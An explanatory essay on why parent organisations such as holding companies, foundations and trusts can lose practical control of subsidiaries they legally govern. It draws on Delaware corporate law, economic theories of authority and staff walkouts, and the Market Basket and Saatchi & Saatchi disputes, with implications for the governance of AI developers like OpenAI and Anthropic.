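# How parent organisations lose control they legally hold, and what this means for AI developers

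## What it means to control an organisation

Formal authority over an organisation is the legal right to make decisions for it, such as appointing and removing directors or a chief executive. De facto control is the ability to have one's decisions carried out, with or without the legal right to make them. The same people usually have both, so the difference rarely matters until a parent tries to overrule or replace the management, the executives who run the organisation day to day. A parent is any body with formal authority over an organisation, such as a company, foundation, nonprofit or trust. Some leading AI developers have parents. A nonprofit foundation has formal authority over OpenAI, and a trust elects directors at Anthropic. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back in the job five days later.

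In an invented case, a holding company called Harrow owns 80% of Calder, which makes laboratory instruments. On Friday, Calder's board, where Harrow's nominees have the majority, votes to replace the chief executive. The vote is valid. On Monday the new chief executive can't log on because the head of IT is waiting to hear from the old one. The bank still has the old chief executive's signature on file. Most of the engineers are in a café with him, hearing about the company he plans to start. Harrow still has all its rights over Calder, but nobody there is doing what it asked.

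### From the owner's vote to the staff

Delaware law is a convenient guide to how a shareholder's orders are supposed to reach management, since most large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, incorporate there. Even a shareholder with 80% of a Delaware company does not ordinarily sack its chief executive directly. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the company or directs those who do, and the bylaws or the board determine who becomes an officer. A majority shareholder acts through the board, because holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove directors with or without cause. The *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter lets them do this without a meeting, by signing a written consent and delivering it to the company, unless the company's charter rules this out. Boards with staggered terms are a common exception.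 Shareholders can normally remove their directors only for cause, so a new majority owner may have to wait for two annual elections before its nominees outnumber the other directors.

All of this assumes that everyone agrees who owns the shares. In *Edmondson v. Oakes*, Vice Chancellor Will (2026) dealt with a parent that had never checked whether its shares had been issued. Teliporter Holdings, a British company that runs pop-up shops for music acts, set up an American subsidiary in April 2025 to sell merchandise on the Oasis reunion tour. The subsidiary's only director was its local manager, Roy Mitchell Edmondson. Teliporter's agent emailed him a document that would issue the first ten shares to the parent, but he never signed it and told no one. The parent paid for everything, and Edmondson kept asking its permission for things. In October, unhappy about his own pay, he issued 150 shares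 to himself and two associates. Over the next two weeks he removed the parent's finance manager from the bank account, certified to the bank that he owned the whole company, and changed its name.

The next link is the board's vote. A majority of directors makes a quorum and a majority of those present decides, unless the company's own documents require more. In March 2025, three of the five directors of Altumind, a small IT services company, voted to strip the other two of their posts as officers. The bylaws let a majority do this at any time, and the notice of the meeting went out early enough. But the agenda did not mention any dismissal and proposed a bigger role for one of the two men. Will (2025), in *Ghatty v. Mudili*, ruled that both men kept their posts. Delaware judges test a corporate act first for legal power and then for fairness, and this one failed the second test. However,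 according to Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds CEO Termination Under the Business Judgment Rule*, directors can stay silent about an item before a regular board meeting, though they can't mislead colleagues about it.

After a valid vote, the winners still have to convince outsiders such as registers and banks, which act on paperwork and often can't tell which of two sets of papers is valid. One of the men the Altumind directors voted out was the only authorised signatory on the company's bank account. The majority's lawyer sent the bank the new resolutions on 10 April, and the next day the other side's lawyer told the bank that they were defective. The majority said that the bank would switch signatories only once the old one had signed off, and that he refused. Will noted that the trial record held no evidence of this, so this is only the majority's account, though a bank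 would understandably prefer to wait. Edmondson, by contrast, benefited from holding plausible documents. In late October, Teliporter's finance manager discovered that one of Edmondson's associates had become a signatory.

Inside the company, a parent's control depends on routine tasks. Someone has to reset the administrator passwords, release the payroll and let the new chief executive into the building. Shareholders don't vote on these things. Each depends on an employee who decides whose instructions to follow, possibly over a weekend and with poor information. The parent also needs hundreds of other people to turn up and do the work. It can replace a head of IT who won't cooperate, but it can't replace the whole engineering department within a few days.

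### Kinds of parent

Harrow is a majority shareholder, the simplest kind of parent. It can change the board when it likes, it probably has its own managers to send in, and it has money at stake.

Because a joint-venture partner shares ownership of the company, much of its power comes from contractual rights, such as the right to name certain directors or veto the budget. The Delaware Code allows a company to grant its stockholders such rights by contract, despite the board's general power to manage. A veto is much less useful for getting things done than for blocking them. If a deadlock between the partners' directors threatens the business with irreparable injury, a stockholder can ask the court to appoint a custodian to run it.

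Foundations, nonprofits and purpose trusts have no owners. A foundation is a legal body with assets and a stated purpose, and its board votes any shares it holds. If those shares carry the controlling votes in a business, that business is a foundation-owned company. An American nonprofit is a corporation that may not pay out its profits to insiders. Some nonprofits have members who elect the board, and in many others the directors choose their own successors. In a purpose trust, trustees hold property to advance a purpose rather than to benefit named people, and they vote any shares included in that property.

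A parent with no owners is hard to buy, but it also tends to have few resources for supervising a business. A foundation's board may consist of a few part-time members with a small staff, who know the business mainly through what its management tells them. Such a board would probably struggle to run Calder at short notice. Some foundations are rich and well staffed, but a foundation can have the same legal powers as a company like Harrow and far less practical means of using them.

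### Public benefit corporations and mission locks

A parent without owners often exists to protect a purpose, and the company below it may also have a purpose written into its charter. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both PBCs. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company don't have this legal duty, as Practical Law (2020) explains.

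The duty is light, though. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors meet it if their decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The people the purpose is meant to help have no claim against the directors. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the duty, and only if together they own at least 2% of the shares. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million worth of shares is enough when that is less than 2%. In a private company worth $100 billion, 2% is about $2 billion of stock. The company must report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

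The public benefit corporation form lets directors favour the mission, but does little to make them do so or to keep the mission in place. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) contained a section on special votes for certain amendments and mergers. A guide from the Association of American Law Schools (2021) has an appendix on when that section required a two-thirds vote. The current version of the section does not require one.

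Founders who want something stronger add a mission lock, a legal arrangement meant to stop owners or managers from abandoning the organisation's stated purpose. The mission body is the board, foundation or trust that holds the resulting powers. A lock can give a foundation most of the votes, or it can use a special class of shares. A Delaware charter can let one class of shareholders elect some of the directors, and then only that class can remove those directors without cause. A trust with a handful of these shares and almost no money in the company can therefore elect directors whom the ordinary investors cannot remove without cause.

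A lock of this sort works at the top of the chain, by settling who may vote for whom. A mission body can still have as much trouble as Harrow with the bank, the passwords and the engineers in the café. It may perhaps have more, since investors and employees may both have a financial stake in the decision it wants to stop.

### What a court can settle

If Calder's old chief executive claims that he is still in office, Harrow can go to court. In Delaware it would use section 225 of the state's corporation law, which lets the Court of Chancery, a business court that sits without a jury, decide who validly holds a post. Any stockholder or director can apply, as can an officer whose title is disputed. The court can order a new election if it finds that no valid one took place, and it can compel the production of company records. Harrow wouldn't have to serve the people claiming the office in person,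 because delivering the papers to the company's registered agent in Delaware counts as serving them too. Section 225 cases can also involve nonprofits. *Chancery Determines Proper Board Membership in § 225 Action* (2025) describes a ruling on who had lawfully sat on the board of a corporation with no stock. Employees, customers and members of the public have no standing to start such a case.

The main attraction of a Section 225 case is its speed. McNally (2017), in *Be Careful What You Ask For in a Section 225 Case*, puts the time from complaint to trial at 90 days or less. Both cases above went to trial after about two months, and the decisions came 70 days after filing for Teliporter and 140 for Altumind. A larger dispute at Market Basket, a New England supermarket chain with over 30,000 employees, took longer. Its directors dismissed their chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, in September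 2025 and sued the same day, 9 September (Demoulas, 2025, *Defendant's Answer to Verified Complaint Pursuant to 8 Del. C. § 225(a)*), to have the dismissal confirmed. Vice Chancellor Laster (2026), in *DSM Holdco, Inc. v. Demoulas*, ruled for the directors on 20 April, more than seven months later.

While a case is pending, the court often imposes a status quo order, which limits what the rivals for control may do with the company. Potter Anderson's *Genger v. TR Investors, LLC, et al* reports a $3.2 million sanction against Ari Genger for breaching such an order by deleting files and wiping disk space during a fight for control of Trans-Resources.

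The proceeding is fast because its scope is narrow. *Delaware Supreme Court Addressed Electronic Discovery Issues and DGCL Section 225 Claims* (2011) explains that the court determines the lawful directors and officers and leaves other claims to slower, ordinary lawsuits. The court may have to decide who owns the shares to do this, but Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains Scope Of Section 225 Case* notes that such findings generally don't bind people who were not parties. The winner can gain little beyond the ruling itself, as Teliporter's victory shows. Will found that the parent could vote its ten shares and disregarded Edmondson's 150, but she awarded no damages and did not remove him. The parent was now free to remove him itself by signing a consent.

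A judgment about who holds an office also does not bind everyone who works at the company. The court can punish directors and officers for contempt if they disobey it, and under the same Delaware Code provision it can fine a disobedient company up to $5,000. Market Basket needed a separate injunction against two suspended lieutenants of Demoulas who, Laster found, had visited more than twenty-five company properties to press employees to support him. A court can keep people out of a shop, but American courts do not order employees to stay in a job they want to leave. When an earlier Market Basket board dismissed Demoulas in 2014, a walkout and boycott eventually closed every store, and a ruling on who was chief executive would not have reopened them.

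### Five facts to watch

Whether Harrow gets Calder back depends on five things, and the same five are worth looking for in any real dispute.

The first is who can leave. Calder's engineers are in a stronger position if the old chief executive has investors ready to pay them than if he has only a plan. A party's outside option is what it gets by walking away from a dispute, and much of its bargaining power depends on it. Harrow can also absorb the loss of three engineers more easily than the loss of sixty, so each engineer's choice depends partly on what the others seem likely to do.

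Harrow's control also depends on who holds the assets. If Harrow itself owns the patents, the brand and the lease, the people who leave will have to start again without them. But if most of the value is in the engineers' knowledge, or in a licence in the old chief executive's name, they can take it with them, and Harrow's 80% stake will be worth little.

The third thing to watch is the organisation's partners, meaning its banks, suppliers, big customers and lenders. They have no vote at Calder, yet any of them can decide who controls it by choosing which side to deal with. A bank that freezes the account until the two sides agree helps whichever side can go longer without cash, even if it thinks of itself as neutral.

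The fourth fact is how fast a court or government acts compared with how fast the business falls apart. A trial within two months is quick for litigation, but it could come too late for a company whose staff could have new contracts within days. OpenAI's dispute was over in less than a week.

Finally, control depends on what the parent is willing to lose. Harrow could shut Calder down, or run it half-empty for a year while it hires new engineers. If the staff believe it would do so, they may well come back. Teliporter was prepared to go some way in this direction. Six days after Edmondson revealed that he had never signed the share document, it had set up a second American company to take over the work of the first. It did not wait for the judgment, which came more than three months later.

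## When a parent can afford to enforce its decision

By Monday afternoon Harrow must either insist on the new chief executive and risk losing the engineers, or take the old one back and accept that he runs Calder in practice. Insisting makes sense only if the staff are likely enough to accept the decision, and there are four well-known theories of why staff do.

### Why anyone obeys an owner

Chester Barnard, then head of the New Jersey Bell telephone company, argued in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) that an order has authority only if the person who receives it accepts it. People accept an order when they understand it, can carry it out, and believe that it fits both the organisation's purpose and their own interests. Most orders at work fall within what Barnard called a zone of indifference, where people comply without thinking about it. The zone is wide for someone who gets a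 lot out of the job and narrow for someone who is barely persuaded to stay. Calder's engineers would probably accept a new expenses policy from Harrow without question. But if Harrow ordered them to stop working for the man they are having coffee with, Barnard's theory predicts that each of them would think about whether to obey.

*Disobedience and Authority* (Marino, Matsusaka and Zábojník, 2006) builds an economic model on the same idea. The manager in the model can't do the work himself and relies mainly on dismissal to enforce his orders. Staff can ignore him if they are expensive to replace or wouldn't much mind looking for another job, even if they know nothing he doesn't. An order that staff ignore can still be worth giving, because the manager learns whom to replace, but only if good replacements are cheap enough. If each extra dismissal costs more than the last, a manager with too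 many subordinates can't enforce his orders, which is roughly Harrow's difficulty with a whole engineering department.

The three economists also checked the model against a national survey of organisations from 1996–97 and 2002. Workers had more autonomy where they were costly to replace and had good jobs to go to. The survey covers how people carry out ordinary tasks, so it is only indirect evidence about staff who reject a new chief executive.

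Barnard's theory leaves it unclear why owners get their way as often as they do. The economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore explained this through assets. No contract covers every use of an asset, so somebody needs the right to decide the uses it leaves out. Economists now call these rights residual control rights, and Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, defined ownership as the purchase of them. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, reduced them to the power to keep other people away from the asset. Nobody can own an engineer, but the owner of a laboratory can lock her out of it, so she has a reason to please the owner if she needs the laboratory to be productive.

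Hart and Moore illustrate this with a chef on a yacht. The chef can spend 100 to learn a cuisine that is worth 240 to one rich customer and nothing to anyone else, and he can cook it only on this yacht. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later have to bargain with both the skipper and the customer. An even three-way split would give him 80, which is less than he spent, so he doesn't learn it. If the customer owns the yacht, the two of them can replace the skipper. The chef then gets half, or 120, so he learns it. His decision depends on who will later control his access to the galley. In the same way, engineers who can build instruments only with Harrow's patents will have spent years making themselves useful to Harrow. The theory predicts that a dismissal will hold when the parent owns something the staff can't work without.

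However, Harrow can lock people out only if someone at Calder changes the passwords. Ownership is also worth much less if the staff are hard to replace, as Hart (2017) points out in his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*. He imagines a power station that buys the coal mine next door so that it can order the mine's manager to dig cleaner coal. If the manager refuses, the new owner can dismiss her. But if nobody else can run the mine, she can demand a huge pay rise for obeying, and the purchase has achieved little.

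Rajan and Zingales (1998), in *Power in a Theory of the Firm*, therefore looked beyond ownership to access to critical resources, which can be people or ideas as well as property. Their 2001 paper, *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, illustrates the theory with the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi. When institutional investors tried to cut the pay of its chairman, Maurice Saatchi, he left and took many key executives and some important clients with him. They were used to working with him and would have been much less productive without him. The shareholders still owned the agency but had never controlled those relationships. Rajan and Zingales argue that the directors should have stepped in much earlier, by deciding who reported to whom and who saw which clients. On this view, Harrow's chances depend heavily on whether Calder's biggest customers know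 anyone there besides the old chief executive.

A parent also needs to know what is going on. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a principal, such as a board, and an agent, such as a chief executive, who each try to find out which project is best. If the principal finds out, she picks the project she prefers. If she doesn't, she approves whatever the agent proposes, because a blind choice could be disastrous and his favourite is usually tolerable. Suppose a board learns enough to judge for itself one time in five, and management learns enough to make a proposal four times in five. The board then makes its own choice in 20% of cases and approves management's choice in 64% (0.8 × 0.8). In the other 16%, nobody knows enough to act. Management therefore makes most of the decisions, even though the board has full formal authority throughout.

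Aghion and Tirole show that a principal is more likely to approve proposals without checking them when she has too many subordinates to supervise or the decision is urgent. Several owners who share the profits can also check too little, because each is tempted to leave it to the others. If the two sides want very different things, the agent does better by withholding what he knows, so a board may learn least when it most needs information. Looser control can be reasonable, because closely supervised managers show less initiative. But in this model the principal can always overrule the agent and nobody quits, so the theory is better at explaining how Harrow came to know so little about Calder's engineers than at predicting what they will do now.

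### Harrow's sum

Suppose Calder is worth 90 to Harrow if the dismissal holds and 30 if the staff leave. If Harrow gives in, Calder is worth 60, because the old chief executive will be harder to overrule from now on. Let p be the chance that the dismissal holds. Harrow should enforce its decision when

90p + 30(1 − p) > 60,

which means when p is above 0.5.

The 30 is the value of what the staff can't take with them, such as the patents, the brand and the lease. It assumes that nobody else can use Calder's technology. Suppose instead that a partner, perhaps a distributor, has a licence to make the same instruments. It could hire the engineers and be selling against Calder within months. What remains of Calder might then be worth only 10 to Harrow, and the condition becomes

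90p + 10(1 − p) > 60,

so p must now exceed 0.625. Harrow needs to be more confident of winning, even though its legal rights over Calder and the value of a successful dismissal are the same as before.

In general, if the firm is worth H when the dismissal holds, R when the staff leave and G when the parent gives in, the parent should enforce when p is greater than (G − R)/(H − R). This threshold is lower when giving in would leave the parent with less. If Harrow has a dozen other subsidiaries whose managers are watching, giving in at Calder might leave it with 40 rather than 60. If a walkout would leave it with 30, it should then enforce whenever p is above one in six.

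This sum resolves most of the disagreement between the four theories. Barnard's acceptance of orders is roughly what p measures. Owning the patents raises R and probably p as well, since the engineers have less to leave for. The relationships that Rajan and Zingales describe can lower both. Aghion and Tirole's point is that Harrow may not know p. The people best placed to correct its estimate are in the café. If Harrow believes p is 0.7 when it is really 0.4, it will enforce a decision worth 54 on average when giving in would have been worth 60.

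### Why staff leave together

Suppose that staying at Calder is worth 10 − 12x to an engineer, where x is the share of her colleagues who leave. She gets 10 if they all stay, but −2 if they all leave and she remains at a failing company. Leaving is worth 4, whatever the others do. She should stay if 10 − 12x is more than 4, which is true when fewer than half of her colleagues leave.

If the engineers all expect each other to stay, they all stay and get 10 each. If they all expect a walkout, they all leave and get 4 each. Both outcomes are stable, although every engineer prefers the first. So a mass walkout does not prove that the staff wanted to leave, since each may have left because they expected the others to.

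Now suppose that a rival guarantees each engineer a job, which raises the value of leaving from 4 to 7. Staying is better only while 10 − 12x is more than 7, so the tipping share falls from one half to one quarter. Even if some engineers don't accept the offer, it makes a walkout easier to start, because each engineer now needs to believe only that a quarter of the others will leave.

Harrow is worse off in two ways if the rival is also the partner with the licence. The guaranteed jobs make a walkout more likely, so p falls. The licence reduces what Harrow would have left after a walkout, so the p it needs rises from 0.5 to 0.625. A partner in this position can settle a dispute by making an offer, even if nobody accepts it.

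Harrow can't prevent this by having the engineers promise to stay. Maug (2025), in *Financing Human Capital*, explains that employees cannot commit themselves to long-term contracts because their skills are inseparable from them. A parent can instead make leaving expensive. Rajan and Zingales suggest granting shares that employees receive in full only if they stay for some years. If an engineer would forfeit shares worth 3, the rival's offer of 7 is worth only 4 to her, and the tipping share goes back up to one half. But a rival can pay her for the lost shares.

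Even with jobs guaranteed, the engineers need to find out what the others will do. Suppose Calder has 100 engineers, and 60 would leave if they thought at least 30 others would. If each of the 60 guesses that only ten people feel the same way, nobody leaves. A public letter whose signatories threaten to resign unless the old chief executive returns can change this within hours. Each engineer can count the names and see that everyone else can count them too, which she couldn't learn from private conversations. This matters because her colleagues' decisions also depend on what they expect others to do. At OpenAI in November 2023, staff signed such a letter during a revolt that involved more than 700 employees, according to Gadinis (2026), and Microsoft threatened to hire them.

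The number of signatures a letter needs depends on whether the engineers have other jobs to go to. Thirty would be enough to persuade an engineer with a guaranteed job, if she believes the signatories will really leave, but an engineer with no offer would want to see more than 50. Signing is much easier than resigning, and some people will sign hoping that Harrow will give in and they won't have to leave. If Harrow could convince them that it won't give in, the letter would lose some of its appeal. The first signatories take the most risk, so the organisers may collect names privately and publish the letter only when they have plenty.

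### When the parent is a mission body

Suppose now that Calder's parent is a foundation, set up partly to keep Calder's instruments out of weapons laboratories, and that it has dismissed the chief executive because he was about to sell to one. The foundation cares about the mission more than the value of its shares, so its calculation is different. A dismissal that holds is still worth 90, and giving in is still worth 60 because the foundation would keep its votes and some influence over later sales. If the staff leave and nobody makes the instruments any more, the company is ruined but the weapons laboratories get nothing, an outcome we can value at 70.

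Since 70 is more than 60, the foundation should enforce its decision even if the staff will almost certainly leave. Harrow could never say this of its own decision. Staff who expect a commercial parent to back down have less reason to expect it of the foundation, so a mission body's indifference to money looks like a great advantage.

But engineers who walk out may build the same instruments at a new company. The weapons laboratories would then get what they wanted, and the foundation would have no votes at the new company and no way to find out what it is doing. That outcome might be worth 0. If it is certain to follow a walkout, the foundation should enforce only when 90p is greater than 60, so when p is above two thirds. That threshold is higher than the one Harrow faced even with a rival licensee.

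This is the re-formation problem, in which a mission body destroys the firm but fails to stop the work. Harrow would lose some money to the new company as a competitor, but for the foundation, the new company's existence defeats the purpose of the dismissal. If q is the chance that the work resumes elsewhere after a walkout, the walkout is worth 70(1 − q) to the foundation. Once q is more than one in seven, this value falls below 60, and the foundation has to worry about p like any other parent.

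Rajan and Zingales argue that re-formation became easier as finance became easier to get, since a group of managers who fall out with their parent can raise money and replicate its assets. They cite Amar Bhide's figure that 71% of the companies in the Inc 500, a list of young, fast-growing firms, had founders who were exploiting an opportunity their previous employer had created. The list leaves out firms that failed, so a foundation can't use the figure to estimate how often its departing staff would succeed. The figure does suggest that starting again with a former employer's ideas is a common way to build a company.

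Money may be even easier to find when investors dislike the mission body's decision. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, describe a conflict built into OpenAI and Anthropic, which raise funds from profit-seeking investors but let self-appointed individuals decide how much profit to sacrifice. Investors whose profits have just been sacrificed have an obvious motive to fund the people who walked out.

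Rajan and Zingales write that patents help protect a firm from employees who leave to compete with it, though those employees often know how to get around them. A better defence, they say, is to innovate quickly and have a large core of specialised staff, because the leavers' technology may be out of date by the time they have set up. That defence works only while the old firm is still running, so it would not help the foundation once everyone has left Calder. The foundation would have to rely on whatever it can enforce against outsiders, such as patents or exclusive supply contracts. If these only delay the new company, the foundation has to decide how much a delay is worth.

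### What the sums leave out

In practice, a parent and the staff can usually settle. In Hart and Moore's theory, the two sides see the same facts and strike a bargain once a dispute arises, so nobody destroys a valuable firm. Harrow could offer a successor whom the engineers trust, or let the old chief executive stay for six months. Either compromise would often leave both sides better off than a walkout. The model above leaves out such compromises, so it fits best when people are angry or have only a weekend to decide.

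The engineers in the model are also all alike and choose at the same moment. In reality, mortgages or visas tie some to the job, while a few will leave on principle whatever the others do. Those few may bring the total close to the tipping share for everyone else. Customers and suppliers can also join in, as customers did in the Market Basket boycott of 2014.

Known disputes are an unrepresentative sample for estimating how large p usually is. A chief executive who expects to lose will often resign without a fight, and a parent that expects to lose may never attempt the dismissal, so neither case makes the news. The public disputes tend to be those in which both sides thought they could win and at least one misjudged its chances.

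An observer who sees only the public disputes can't tell how often parents lose overall. Suppose there are 100 disputes, ten become public, and the parent loses six of those ten, which suggests a loss rate of 60%. If the chief executive quietly gives way in 70 of the other 90 and the parent gives way in 20, parents lose 26 of the 100. If those two numbers are reversed, parents lose 76.

Researchers can sometimes study a quiet dispute. *Exit, voice, loyalty, and … disobedience* draws on more than 50,000 pages of documents left by the head of a large French firm whose only shareholder was the state. The documents, which date from 1945 to 1955, record several critical moments when he disobeyed the state or threatened to. Hardly any cases exist, public or private, for mission bodies with power over investors. Fortune (2026) counts only three companies that have ever installed such a body in a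 for-profit structure.

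## Staff, suppliers and customers who follow a dismissed manager

Market Basket has dismissed Arthur T. Demoulas as chief executive twice. Directors aligned with his cousins dismissed him in June 2014, but nine weeks later the cousins agreed to sell the company to him and his sisters. Directors elected by the sisters dismissed him again in September 2025, and this time a court upheld the dismissal and he did not return. He fought back in much the same way both times, which makes the two disputes easy to compare.

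### The walkout of 2014

The founders' sons, George and Telemachus Demoulas, took over the chain. George later died, and in 1990 his family sued Telemachus's family for fraudulently transferring stock to itself, and won. The two branches continued to share a seven-member board. Each named two directors, and they chose the other three together. George's branch owned 50.5% of the shares and Telemachus's 49.5%, but one relative on George's side usually voted with Telemachus's son, Arthur T., so in practice Arthur T. had the majority.

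Demoulas became chief executive in 2008. Laster, the judge in the 2025 case, calls him an excellent operator who saw little need for a board. In 2012 Demoulas told the directors that there was "only one boss in the company". After the relative changed sides, George's branch replaced two directors. On 23 June 2014 the new majority dismissed Demoulas for refusing to give the board information or meet its members, and hired two outsiders to run the company jointly.

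Protests began the next day, but the stores stayed stocked for more than three weeks. On 18 July warehouse and office workers walked out, and deliveries largely stopped. The company dismissed eight of the organisers two days later, but this didn't restart deliveries. A few hundred warehouse workers could empty the shelves in all 71 Market Basket stores, so most of the shop staff didn't need to resign or even strike for sales to collapse.

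Customers boycotted the chain and taped receipts from rival supermarkets to its windows. Many suppliers refused to fill its orders. The company lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and nearly went bankrupt, according to Laster. Bill Shea, a director at the time, testified that most of the employees "were on the street" and that all the stores eventually closed.

Demoulas says he had nothing to do with this. Laster didn't believe him. Demoulas had asked his top lieutenant more than once whether they could get store managers to lock the doors if the other branch fired him. But shoppers didn't take orders from Demoulas, and they stayed away for weeks. Many of them, like the staff, thought the cousins would pay themselves dividends at the expense of low prices and the employees' profit-sharing plan.

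In July Demoulas proposed that he and his three sisters buy the cousins out. The governors of Massachusetts and New Hampshire, Deval Patrick and Maggie Hassan, joined the talks in August and urged both sides to settle, though neither governor had the power to force a settlement. On 27 August the cousins agreed to sell for $1.6 billion. The buyers borrowed the whole amount through a new holding company. The sale closed in December, and Demoulas returned as chief executive.

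The cousins could give in and leave with $1.6 billion, and the company they were fighting over was losing value every day, so staff had good reason to hope that they would back down. Harrow, in the earlier example, doesn't have that option. If it gives in, it still owns a company run by a man it failed to remove.

### The suspension of 2025

After the buyout, Demoulas owned 28.4% of the company, each of his three sisters owned 20.4%, and a trust for their fourteen children held the rest. The sisters together held 61.2%, which they used to change the five-member board gradually. In February 2019 they appointed Steve Collins, an investor with retail experience. Jay Hachigian, a corporate lawyer, followed in early 2021, and Michael Keyes, a property executive, in October 2023, which gave the new directors a majority.

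Demoulas refused to meet Collins or Hachigian before they joined the board. Afterwards he wouldn't give them his mobile number, didn't want them visiting headquarters, and brought no other managers to board meetings. Like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal, they had full authority but very little information on which to base a decision. The company's lenders had been better able to make him share information. Market Basket produced a budget for its board in 2019, 2020 and 2021 because its loan documents required one, and Demoulas stopped providing it as soon as the company had repaid the loan.

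In August 2024 the three directors gave him a list of five requests: forward-looking budgets, a say in projects above $10 million, presentations from the heads of key departments, no celebration of the 2014 walkout, and a successor from outside his own family. Five days later a media campaign celebrating the walkout's tenth anniversary began. At the next meeting, in January 2025, he asked each director in turn whether they would dismiss him.

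The directors started to plan for Demoulas's possible departure. Within days Hachigian had asked a friend of one of the sisters about serving as interim chief executive. He and Collins also asked a recently retired executive, who doubted that the staff would walk out. But in April one sister's son, who ran the deli department, told them that Demoulas's lieutenants were pressing store managers to be ready to choose sides. A retired executive had heard the same. Then the directors learned that Demoulas had paid the staff $15 million in thanks for 2014 without asking the board, an average of about $500 for each of the 30,000 employees.

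The three hired a law firm and three public relations firms and began drafting suspension letters. On 16 May they formed an executive committee made up of themselves, which let them act without Shea, by then Demoulas's only ally on the board. On 28 May Hachigian and Collins hand-delivered the letters, which suspended Demoulas, his two chief lieutenants, his two children and his brother-in-law, all on full pay, while the law firm investigated. A group of existing executives ran the business in the meantime.

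Demoulas hired a publicist, whose firm set up a website that published the directors' and sisters' contact details. Death threats followed. On 1 August the *Boston Globe* ran an opinion article calling for a boycott, and the campaign's social media account repeated the call. The two lieutenants visited company properties until the injunction stopped them. Laster doesn't say how many employees protested, but he describes the summer in detail and mentions no mass walkout, closed stores or suppliers refusing orders.

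The law firm reported on 2 September that Demoulas had "condoned, and more likely orchestrated" a plan for another walkout. It had interviewed 24 current and former employees, but it was not neutral, because it worked for the directors and later represented them in court. Mediation failed, and on 9 September the board dismissed him. The chief financial officer, Donald Mulligan, became interim chief executive. Bruce Casassa is now president.

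By the time of the trial, nobody disputed that the vote was valid. Demoulas wanted his job back and no compensation, according to Boston 25 News. He argued that the directors had acted in bad faith to please his sisters. To win, he had to prove this of at least two of the three directors, and Laster found that he had not. Goodwin's *There's Only One Boss* (2026), a law firm's note for company boards, concludes that good process often decides such cases. Good process did decide this case in court, but the ruling came almost eleven months after the suspension. The stores had run without Demoulas throughout, and Laster observed that the company was performing well.

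### Why the second dismissal held

The most obvious difference is who held the shares Demoulas needed. In 2014 he needed to buy half the company and his sisters were buying with him, but in 2025 he would have had to buy them out. Collins had valued the business at $4.8 billion or more, so their 61.2% was worth about $2.9 billion before debts. The sisters had also spent six years trying to get more say in the company, so they were unlikely to sell. A walkout could still have hurt them, but it was not obvious how it could lead to a sale.

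This explains why the owners would probably have held out, but not fully why they never had to, since many employees may not have known what the sisters would accept.

The choice of whom to remove seems to have mattered. In 2014 most of the organisers kept their jobs, their phones and their authority over other staff for almost four weeks after the dismissal, whereas in 2025 the likely organisers were removed on the same day as their boss. In the walkout model, each employee's decision depends on what she expects the others to do, which is harder to find out when the people who would normally tell her are not allowed to speak to her. Removing the two lieutenants did not silence them, because they still got into company properties. But they were trespassing, and a store manager who helped them was taking a risk.

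In 2025 the staff also knew the people who took over. The board put existing executives in charge, and the interim chief executive had been Demoulas's own finance chief. The cousins, by contrast, had brought in two outsiders, whose arrival could easily be taken as the first stage of a sale or a round of cuts. Suspending Demoulas rather than dismissing him may also have helped. He spent fifteen weeks on full pay while an investigation was pending, so there was no obvious day for staff to walk out.

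It is harder to say how much the staff feared for their benefits. None of the five requests touched pay, prices or the profit-sharing plan. Demoulas's campaign still portrayed the sisters as greedy, and it could point to the $630 million in distributions that the company had committed to its owners for 2021 to 2025, though he had agreed to the first $230 million himself. In 2014 the board's stated complaint had also been about information rather than wages, yet staff feared for their benefits. Without a survey of employees from either year, one can say only that the later board gave them less reason to fear.

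Demoulas had poor alternatives to Market Basket both times, so they can't explain the difference. The company owns the property under eighty of its ninety stores, and he could not have opened a rival chain in time to hire anyone. A boycott would also have damaged his own stake, worth roughly $1.4 billion on Collins's valuation. In 2014, unlike the second time, he had a way to buy the company.

With only two disputes and so many changes between them, nobody can say how much each change contributed. The memory of 2014 could have helped or hindered another walkout, since the staff knew that one could succeed and the directors knew what one would look like. Hachigian objected to the anniversary celebrations for this reason, even though he accepted that they were good publicity for the company.

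### Maurice Saatchi's clients

A manager who walks out of an advertising agency leaves much less behind than a grocer, whose shops stay with the company, as the shareholders of Saatchi & Saatchi discovered in the winter of 1994–95. The London-based group had grown enormously in the 1980s, but its shares had since lost 97% of their value, according to The Independent's *Saatchi to be stripped of name*. David Herro, a fund manager at Harris Associates in Chicago, led a group of investors who wanted to remove Maurice Saatchi, the chairman and co-founder. Saatchi put their combined holding at around 30%. Herro thought Saatchi a "brilliant ad-man with no business sense", according to Shepherd (1995) in *Saatchi shares set for battering*.

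Saatchi lost the chairmanship on 16 December 1994 after an eight-hour meeting. The company offered him the honorary presidency of a subsidiary and gave him until the New Year to decide. In *Conclusion*, Morley and Mort describe an emotional campaign by employees to persuade him to stay.

The investors had been warned. Marketing Week's *Zenith regains 5m from Mars* (1995) reported that John and Forrest Mars, who controlled the confectionery company, had written to say that they might take their business away if Saatchi left. Saatchi's letter turning down the honorary post complained that the advertising company had assessed the loss of business as "a price worth paying", according to The Media Leader. For a while the assessment looked sound. The Independent noted before Christmas that the predicted defections had not happened.

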